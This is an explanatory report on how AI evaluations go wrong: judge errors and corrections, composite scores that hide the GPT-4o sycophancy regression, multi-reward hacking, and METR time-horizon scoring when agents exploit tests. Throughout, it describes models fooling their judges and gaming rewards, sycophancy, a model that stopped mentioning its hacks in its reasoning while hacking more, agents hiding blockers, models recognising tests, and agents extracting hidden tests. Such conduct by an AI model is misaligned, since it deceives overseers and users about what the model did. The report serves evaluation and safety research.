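These figures are conservative because the panel must be unanimous. HealthBench scores show the same pattern in medicine. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

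A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but they are of much the same kinds. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. Both judges' errors were split fairly evenly among accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, reading in a claim the answer never made, and accepting something that was merely on the right topic. A reference judge may therefore make some of the same mistakes as the training judge, even if it comes from another company.

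*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, describes a worse case, in which a model trained on rewards from judges that reason before giving a verdict learned to write answers that fooled the reference judge as well. Its answers reached an 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. Two judges that agree can both be wrong, so somebody has to compare a sample of the reference judge's verdicts with human verdicts.

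Even a judge that applies the rubric perfectly can miss drift that the rubric does not mention. In the experiments with the strong training judge, judges that saw no rubric preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers*. A report should therefore include at least one comparison in which the reference judge sees only the prompt and the answers.

Models don't exploit every flaw in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for planting known biases in a judge and testing whether models learn to exploit them during training. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments in which models began to exploit six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. A short pilot run can therefore show no exploitation even when a model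 would exploit the same judge in a longer run.

Developers who can't afford a panel can use a cheaper warning sign. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measures how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is hidden. The drop shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each of the four runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped improving at about the same time as they did, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

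### Correcting for known errors

If people have labelled some of the answers, a developer can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the score. Two rates describe a judge that passes or fails answers. Sensitivity is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. The correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, is

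true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting a model judge's pass rate for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of a model's answers. The corrected rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.42 / 0.7, which is 60%.

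The raw score is only two points off here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With this judge, raw scores are too high when the true rate is below about 67% and too low when it is above. They also shrink every difference between models. Because the denominator is 0.7, a true gain of ten points appears as seven.

Lee and colleagues checked the method on win rates for six models from Chatbot Arena. They treated the human votes as the truth, used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and set aside a tenth of the votes to estimate the judge's errors. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

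### When training changes the error rates

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new answers as on the labelled ones. Training a model against the judge is likely to break that assumption, because it reinforces answers the judge wrongly passes.

In the earlier example, the judge passes 62% of answers. Suppose the developer measured its specificity before training, and training then teaches the model to write bad answers that look good, so specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If the judge still passes 62%, the true rate is now (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 44%. With the old specificity, the formula still gives 60%. The corrected report would look more careful than one with raw scores, but both would show no change despite a drop of sixteen points.

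Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this mistake:

error = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity stays the same and specificity falls by 0.2, so the error is 0.56 × 0.2 / 0.7, or +16 points. The error is larger for poor judges because the denominator is smaller. If the old sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.35, the same change would produce an error of 32 points.

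A fall to 0.6 is mild compared with what *Rubric Dropout* found. If we take its reference judge as the truth, the medical figures at step 600 imply that the training judge had a sensitivity of 0.95 but a specificity of only 0.19, meaning it passed about four out of five criteria that the answers failed to meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested the same judge, GPT-4o mini, on an untrained model's medical answers and found that it agreed with the majority of the panel on 82.9% of criteria. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how much the judge's accuracy declined. But it does show that good agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee accuracy on answers that a model has optimised for that judge.

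Fiedler's own experiment shows the same failure between two different models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions. A judge read their reasoning, with the final letter removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer, which was known from the answer key. Fiedler treated Qwen as the established model, for which labels already existed, and Gemma as the new one. A starting model and its trained successor are in the same position.

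On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But with Mistral Large as judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind on raw scores, and 33.0 points behind after correcting both models' scores with Qwen's error rates (95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4). The main cause was that Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 74.6% of Gemma's. With another judge, the corrected difference was −21.8 points. The judge's errors lowered Gemma's score here, whereas they would more often raise the score of a model trained against the judge, but the same calculation applies in both cases.

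### Recalibrating on the new model's answers

The remedy is to label answers from the model whose score the report will publish. In practice:

1. Draw a random sample of test prompts and take both the starting model's and the final model's answers to them.
2. Have people label these answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided.
3. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, with margins of error.
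4. Estimate each model's true rate from its own labels and never from the other's.

Step 3 checks the judge as well as providing an input to the correction. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model, along with the difference between the two models. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the biology test, it was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, which was an obvious warning. But a small difference doesn't guarantee that the correction is accurate. On maths questions, the two values were statistically indistinguishable and the models were actually 0.3 points apart, yet the correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

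Fresh labels also need to be numerous. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate over n test answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled good and bad answers. Take 2,000 test answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind. The starting model's 60% then has a margin of about 7 points either way, and the final model's 44% has a margin of about 13. The sixteen-point loss is only just distinguishable from chance.

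A corrected judge can be less precise than the same number of human labels used alone. If people labelled 200 random answers from the final model, without a judge, the margin of error would be about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate when the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena comparisons was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval comparisons.

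A method called PPI++ avoids having to choose. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 43% of the sampled answers, and the judge passes 60% of the sample and 62% of the full set. The sample was evidently a little worse than average, so the method raises the human result by λ times the two-point difference. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 44%. The method chooses λ to minimise the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate stays close to the human result.

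Lee and colleagues show that methods like PPI++ become biased if the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, while the older formula does not. Fiedler shows that the older formula fails if the judge's error rates differ between models. Both are right, and reinforcement learning can cause both problems at once, since it changes how good the answers are and how easily they fool the judge. Labelling a random sample of the final model's own answers removes both problems, so fresh labels matter more than the choice of formula.

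For judges whose errors depend on style, Lee and colleagues also suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and combining the results. This partial fix would handle a model that only writes more long answers than before, but not one that has learned new ways to fool the judge at the same length, unless the error rates are measured on labeled answers from that model.

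No formula can make up for a judge that can barely tell good answers from bad. In the biology test, the older formula with separate error rates for each model gave an interval of −63.5 to +52.8 points for the difference. PPI++ got the direction right, but its estimate of +14.9 was three times the true difference, and its whole interval lay above the true value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result. For a model trained against its own judge, that may mean publishing the human pass rate on a few hundred answers, with its margin of error, as the main result.

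## Averages and composite scores

Suppose a developer scores a model out of 100 on each of five qualities, before and after reinforcement learning, and publishes the plain average. The figures below are invented.

| Component | Before | After | Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 70 | 80 | +10 | +2.0 |
| Coding | 60 | 66 | +6 | +1.2 |
| General knowledge | 75 | 80 | +5 | +1.0 |
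| Following instructions | 70 | 71 | +1 | +0.2 |
| Resistance to sycophancy | 80 | 62 | −18 | −3.6 |
| Average | 71.0 | 71.8 | +0.8 | |

The composite score rises by 0.8 points while resistance to sycophancy falls by 18, even though no judge made a mistake and nobody adjusted a score. Each component has a weight of one fifth, so the drop in resistance to sycophancy lowers the composite by 3.6 points, and the gains in the other four components raise it by 4.4.

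Whether the headline composite score rises or falls depends on the weights. If sycophancy has weight w and the other four components split the remaining weight equally, the composite changes by 5.5 − 23.5w points. It rises by 0.8 points when w is 20% and falls by 0.4 when w is 25%. If the developer leaves sycophancy out, the composite rises by 5.5 points.

Other ways of combining the scores also hide the loss here, which is visible only in the separate rows. The geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, rises from 70.7 to 71.4. The lowest of the five scores also rises, from 60 (coding) to 62 (sycophancy), because the component that fell had started highest.

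### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The training reward was itself a composite. OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. It writes that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behaviour. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

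Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment. Its account doesn't describe retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation.

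Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which cover maths, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, suggested that people liked it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

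OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No deployment test measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of its release process.

The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the things these tests measure, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of feedback.

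OpenAI launched a model with good scores despite some testers' unfavourable impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision worked much like an average, though the company doesn't describe computing one. Many favourable measurements outweighed a few unfavourable impressions, and sycophancy, which nobody had measured, had a weight of zero. Lambert (2025) says in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that hundreds of signals are available before such a release. He argues that with so many measurements, researchers can easily think they have measured everything important.

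By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Lambert calls the model's flattery a training and evaluation error, though some people in the AI community suspected that OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He reports that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention. Outsiders can't check his conversations with them, but OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The available evidence fits a measurement failure better than deceit.

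OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and improve its offline and A/B tests. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

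### Sycophancy in newer models

Agreement with mistaken users persisted after that version of GPT-4o. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested a later open model, OLMo 3 7B, which gave up about two thirds of its correct answers under pressure.

In agents, the same weakness can lower task scores. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind benchmark that adds plausible but wrong user suggestions to an agent's tasks. On Terminal-Bench, these suggestions cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The recovery suggests that the model could have rejected some of the bad advice but went along with it. The rest of the drop could also be deference, or the model may have been unable to tell that the advice was wrong.

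These results show how much a single benchmark score can omit. A reader who saw only the 67.4% would not expect it to fall by nearly half when the user is polite but mistaken. The results don't show whether newer models flatter people more or less than the version OpenAI withdrew, because giving up a correct answer or following bad technical advice is different from praising a reckless plan.

### How a combined reward can prefer the worse model

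*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more exact version of Lambert's overly broad claim, made in a discussion of GPT-4o, that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one.

They call each way of answering a policy, and use f for the rule that combines the separate rewards into one number. J_f(π) is the average combined reward of policy π, and J*(π) is its average value by the true standard, meaning what the developer actually wants. Let π_f be a policy with the highest possible combined reward. The combination exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every such π_f, there is some other policy π with

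J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π)

In other words, the policy that the combined reward ranks first is worse, by the true standard, than one it ranks lower.

To show when this happens, Li and colleagues analyse a model with two rewards, which pay 1 or 0. Suppose that one pays for a correct answer to a maths problem and the other for a short answer. The language model can guess, or it can work the problem through. (It can also do something useless that earns neither reward, but training soon eliminates that.) Two numbers describe the situation:

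- η is the chance that an answer earns both rewards, which is the same for guessing and working.
- ρ is the chance that working produces a correct answer in the remaining cases.

A guess is always short and is correct with probability η. A worked answer is short with probability η and correct with probability η + (1 − η)ρ. With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the values in one of the paper's simulations, a guess is correct 10% of the time, while a worked answer is short 10% of the time and correct 91% of the time.

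| Policy | Correct | Short | Plain average of the two rewards | True value if correctness counts for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 100% | 0.550 | 0.19 |
| Work it through | 91% | 10% | 0.505 | 0.83 |

The plain average prefers the policy that is wrong nine times out of ten. The general formula for its advantage is

combined reward for guessing − combined reward for working = (1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one reward − credit for none)

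This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Guessing therefore scores higher under any rule that gives equal credit for either reward and more credit for earning one than for earning none. However good the model is at maths, it can write a short response more reliably than it can earn the correctness reward.

Li and colleagues prove that, in that case, a model trained with an idealised version of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, ends up guessing every time, whatever it did at first. In their simulation, the model starts out nine times as likely to work a problem through as to guess. Training first makes working problems through more common and later replaces it with guessing, so an early checkpoint would look healthy.

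Whether this counts as hacking depends on what the developer wants. If only correctness matters, it is hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If the true standard gives correctness a weight of w_P and brevity a weight of w_A, it is hacking when ρ × w_P is greater than w_A. In the example, ρ × w_P is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and w_A is 0.1, so it is hacking. It would not be hacking if the developer valued a short wrong answer as much as a long right one. A claim that a composite ranks the worse model higher therefore has to state how much each part should count.

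### The same failure in trained models

Li and colleagues also trained real models on hard maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on problems not used in training. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Mean length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
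|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Plain average of both | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

After training on the plain average, answers shrank to a bare guess of about nine tokens. In an example from the paper, a smaller model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. The model worked out the right answer, 4, after training on correctness alone, but wrote only "1" after training on the plain average.

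This failure is visible only in comparison with the model trained on correctness alone. Both components improved relative to the starting model, with the share of problems solved nearly tripling from 7.6% to 22.0% and length falling by 98%. In a similar experiment with programming problems, where the second reward was for fast programs, the damage was also visible in comparison with the starting model. The share solved fell from 45.9% to 35.0%, while training on correctness alone raised it to 59.3%.

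The last row of the table is the best evidence that the fault lies in how the two rewards are combined. It uses the same answer key and 200-token limit as the row above and differs only in the rule for combining them. Someone who audited the two rewards separately would find that one identifies correct answers and the other short ones, as intended.

If a brevity reward is defective because it also rewards wrong answers, then so is almost any secondary reward, whether for speed, format or politeness. Developers add such rewards on the assumption that another reward handles correctness. Some of the paper's other experiments suit the argument less well because they reward negative final answers. Rewarding those answers imitates a flaw in a grader, so in these experiments one of the components really is at fault.

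The GPT-4o update loosely resembles these experiments in that agreeing with users may be an easier way to earn a thumbs-up than helping them. But a thumbs-up is an imperfect measure even by itself, OpenAI's reward had many more parts, and its account doesn't give their weights. The proof covers two all-or-nothing rewards in an idealised setting, and the experiments use artificial secondary rewards on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

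For a published composite score, the definition matters more than the theorem, because anyone comparing two finished models by their average score can choose the worse one for the same reason, even if neither model was trained on that average.

### Components that measure the wrong thing

Separate scores help only if each one measures what it is labeled as measuring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before answering. The model could then avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

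Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Over the same period, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

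The first figure would be misleading by itself. If hacks increased in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became roughly 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A composite score that measured honesty by hacking vocabulary would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, but it is only one comparison on a small run, which Google says was not part of any production model.

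OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A customer who relies on the agent's summary, or a judge that sees only the summary, could mistake unfinished work for finished work.

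OpenAI's phrase "about the same on most tests" summarizes results as an average does, and on its own it would have hidden the omissions. OpenAI also reported the omissions in the launch post, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Those instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so a business that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 needs to know the omission rate without them.

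The unchanged scores may also be less reassuring than they look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that, according to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being tested. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The results don't establish that, because a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. But if two models differ in how often they recognise a test, equal scores are weaker evidence that they behave alike in ordinary use.

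### Setting floors

A floor is a minimum standard that every component must meet, regardless of the average. A fixed minimum can fail to detect drift. In the opening example, both the starting model and the final one would pass a floor of 60 for every component. It works better to limit how far each component may fall below the starting model. With a limit of three points, the 18-point drop would block the release.

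The main drawback is false alarms. A score near 80% on 400 questions has a margin of error of about four points either way, so a three-point limit would sometimes stop a model that had not changed. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. False alarms also become more likely as the number of components grows. If each of twenty independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of models with nothing wrong will fail at least one. Wen and colleagues, whose search service uses limits of this kind, held back three weekly versions because of behaviour alone, apparently due to temporary drift.

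Looser limits cause fewer delays but let small losses add up. If a developer compares each release only with the last one, six releases can each lose three points and together lose the full 18. Also comparing every release with one fixed older model would prevent this.

A floor also needs a measurement, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy in April 2025. Its promise to block launches on qualitative signals fills part of that gap, because testers may notice a change that nobody has built a test for. However, an unfounded impression can delay a good model, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company acted on a valid concern.

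Developers can also build a floor into the reward. The rule in the last row of the Qwen table, which Li and colleagues call trust-anchored gating, gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one, so a model gains nothing from a short guess unless the guess is right. Compared with training on correctness alone, the rule shortened answers by 44% on Qwen3-4B and 33% on a smaller model, and lowered the share of problems solved by about five and three percentage points, respectively.

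Gating requires the developer to decide which reward comes first. The paper's method trains the model briefly on each reward separately and chooses the one that changes the model least, on the theory that exploitable rewards cause larger changes. It chose correctness in every setting tested, but it requires an extra training run for each reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a reward that changes the model little may still not match what the developer wants, and that their method doesn't yet handle several equally important goals, as when a chatbot has to be accurate, safe and candid.

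The first of two simpler fixes that proved unreliable was to reduce the weight of the secondary reward. When the secondary reward was for negative answers, a weight of 10% protected Qwen3-4B, but the smaller model still ended up giving negative answers almost every time. GRPO compares the answers within a group and divides the differences by their standard deviation. When a problem is so hard that no answer in the group is correct, a single reward of 0.1 among zeros therefore has exactly the same effect as a single reward of 1, so reducing the weight makes no difference.

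The other approach gave the model only the lower of the two rewards. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B again collapsed to nine-token answers and solved 21.9% of problems. Under this rule, a long correct answer gets no reward, while a short guess gets the full reward if it happens to be correct.

### Worst-group scores and published weights

Averaging can also hide a loss within a single component. The final score of 62 for resistance to sycophancy could be the average of 78 on maths questions, 70 on medical questions and 38 on personal advice. Reporting the worst-group score, along with the group's name, would reveal the 38 on personal advice. Lambert raises the similar possibility that the withdrawn GPT-4o was a better assistant for most purposes but useless for personal reflection. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, so an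 average weighted towards older uses would have understated the harm.

Worst-group scores are usually too low when the groups are small, because each group's result is noisy and the score is the lowest of them. If a model's true score is 80% in each of ten groups and the test has 40 questions per group, the lowest group will typically score about 70% by chance. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, publish the number of questions in each, and retest the worst group on new questions. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right groups, just as a leaderboard can correct for a style feature only if someone suspects it matters.

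Publishing a composite's weights shows readers how much each component counts. In the opening example, sycophancy counted for 20%, and a weight above about 23% would turn the gain into a loss. Readers could work this out only if the five component scores were public as well as the weights. They also need to know how the scores were scaled, because if the developer first divides each score by its spread across models, equal weights no longer mean that a point of maths counts as much as a point of sycophancy.

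Publishing component scores takes little extra work once the developer has computed the average. Publishing the weights is harder because it commits the developer to a judgement that others can attack, such as how many points of maths are worth one point of candour. The weights inside a training reward may also be commercially valuable, and they could help competitors copy a model's behaviour. A developer can keep those private and still publish the weights behind its headline metric, which reveal nothing about how it trained the model.

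## Scoring runs in which the model exploited the test

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 50, but exploits the test in 20 of those passes. Its score then depends on how the evaluator counts those 20 runs.

| Scoring rule for exploits | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Drop them | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Count them as successes | 50 / 100 | 50% |

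If the score is meant to estimate ability, each rule depends on an assumption about how the agent would have done without the loophole. Counting exploits as failures assumes it would have failed all 20 tasks, and counting them as successes assumes it would have passed them all. Dropping them assumes it would have passed them at the same rate as the other 80. Nobody saw the agent attempt those 20 tasks honestly, so the scores can't show which assumption is closest.

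The choice of rule can also hide what training did. Suppose the agent properly passed 30 of 100 tasks before reinforcement learning, and training then taught it to exploit the tests on 20 others. If exploits count as failures, the score stays at 30%. If the developer drops those runs, it rises to 37.5%, and if they count as successes, it rises to 50%. The developer could truthfully report no change, a modest gain or a large one without disclosing that the exploit rate had risen from zero to 20%.

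"We excluded exploited runs" is also ambiguous, because agents often try an exploit and fail the task anyway. If 10 of the 50 failed runs contained such an attempt and the evaluator drops those runs too, the score becomes 30 / 70, or 43%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the expert, and the time horizon doesn't measure how long it can run unattended.

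For most tasks, METR hires skilled professionals to do the work and averages their successful completion times. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

P(success) = logistic(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%.

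METR looks for exploits before it fits the curve. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on any changes to their scores. METR's standard rule is to count exploits as failures. The whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary in June. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, some of the model's intermediate submissions contained code to find out about the hidden tests, and on another the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

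The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Scoring rule for exploits | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, which is too wide to be a useful measurement.

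METR did not endorse any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Even without the exploits, METR would have had trouble measuring the model with its task suite, because it considers the suite unreliable for any horizon above 16 hours. Two of the three estimates are far above that limit, and so is much of the interval around the third.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was sensible, but the summary doesn't explain how OpenAI scored exploited runs on those benchmarks, so the same problem may affect them. The summary also gives no number for the record cheating rate, so readers can't work out how many exploited runs separate the three capability estimates.

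The scoring rule also affected the result for an earlier OpenAI model, though much less. According to gentic.news, which relayed an observer's account of METR's results, GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 5.7 hours when exploits counted as failures and 13 hours when they counted as successes. These figures are second-hand, and the outlet wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work alone, so they are best treated as approximate.

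Even a difference of that size can change a ranking. The same outlet reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.4 ranks far behind it under one rule and slightly ahead under the other. A fair comparison would apply one rule to both models, since Claude Opus 4.6 also exploits tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites METR's finding that the model tried to exploit tests in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

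### Why dropping runs removes the hardest tasks

Dropping exploited runs neither rewards nor penalizes the model for them, but it can leave some tasks with little or no data because exploits are not spread evenly across tasks. When METR dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's exploited runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

If METR excludes exploited runs, a task with six runs drops out of the analysis when the model exploits all six. Suppose the suite has ten tasks that take an expert longer than 16 hours, and the model exploits every run on six of them. Counting the exploits as failures adds 36 failures and lowers the curve. Excluding those runs leaves only four long tasks, so METR has to extend the curve from shorter tasks into a range with little evidence. Small changes in the curve's slope then move the 50% point by thousands of hours.

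Several of METR's earlier findings suggest that exploits cluster on harder tasks. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 exploited the test in 0.7% of runs on a general task suite. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate above 30% for frontier models on a set of research-engineering tasks, although the two suites differ in more than difficulty. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of over eight hours involved cheating.

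Long tasks are also scarce, because they are expensive to build and to time. The essay *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in METR's original suite, although the leading models of 2025 were improving in that range. METR has since enlarged the suite, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added much longer tasks. With more long tasks, losing a few will matter less, but METR will still have to decide how to score the tasks that a model exploits.

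### What OpenAI could have blocked

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary before METR could publish it. METR writes that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information.

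OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The terms were different for Claude Mythos 5.1 about two months later. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

The published summary includes a record cheating rate and three incompatible estimates, so OpenAI evidently didn't use its right of approval to remove unflattering or messy findings. That is reassuring in this case, but readers can't know what would have happened with a worse result, so METR was right to print the approval terms at the top.

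### What a warning revealed about ability

A study by Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode shows how much scores can differ between these scoring rules across many models. They ran 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and recover a hidden string called the flag. The agents could search the web. Each model attempted each challenge once with no instruction about cheating, once with an ordinary warning to solve the challenge legitimately, and once with a severe warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

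Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges. The solve rate, which the paper defines as passes with no sign of an exploit, was 26.1%, because 78 of the 210 passes involved one. Dropping those 78 runs from the total would give a score of 30.8%, and also dropping the failed exploit attempts would give 38.9%.

Three of the strongest models had the same number of passes without a warning, but their scores differ when exploits no longer count.

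| Model | Passes | Exploited passes | Score if exploits count | Score if dropped | Score if they fail | Clean passes after an ordinary warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19 of 23 | 4 | 83% | 79% | 65% | 17 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 of 23 | 8 | 83% | 73% | 48% | 14 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 of 23 | 11 | 83% | 67% | 35% | 20 of 23 |

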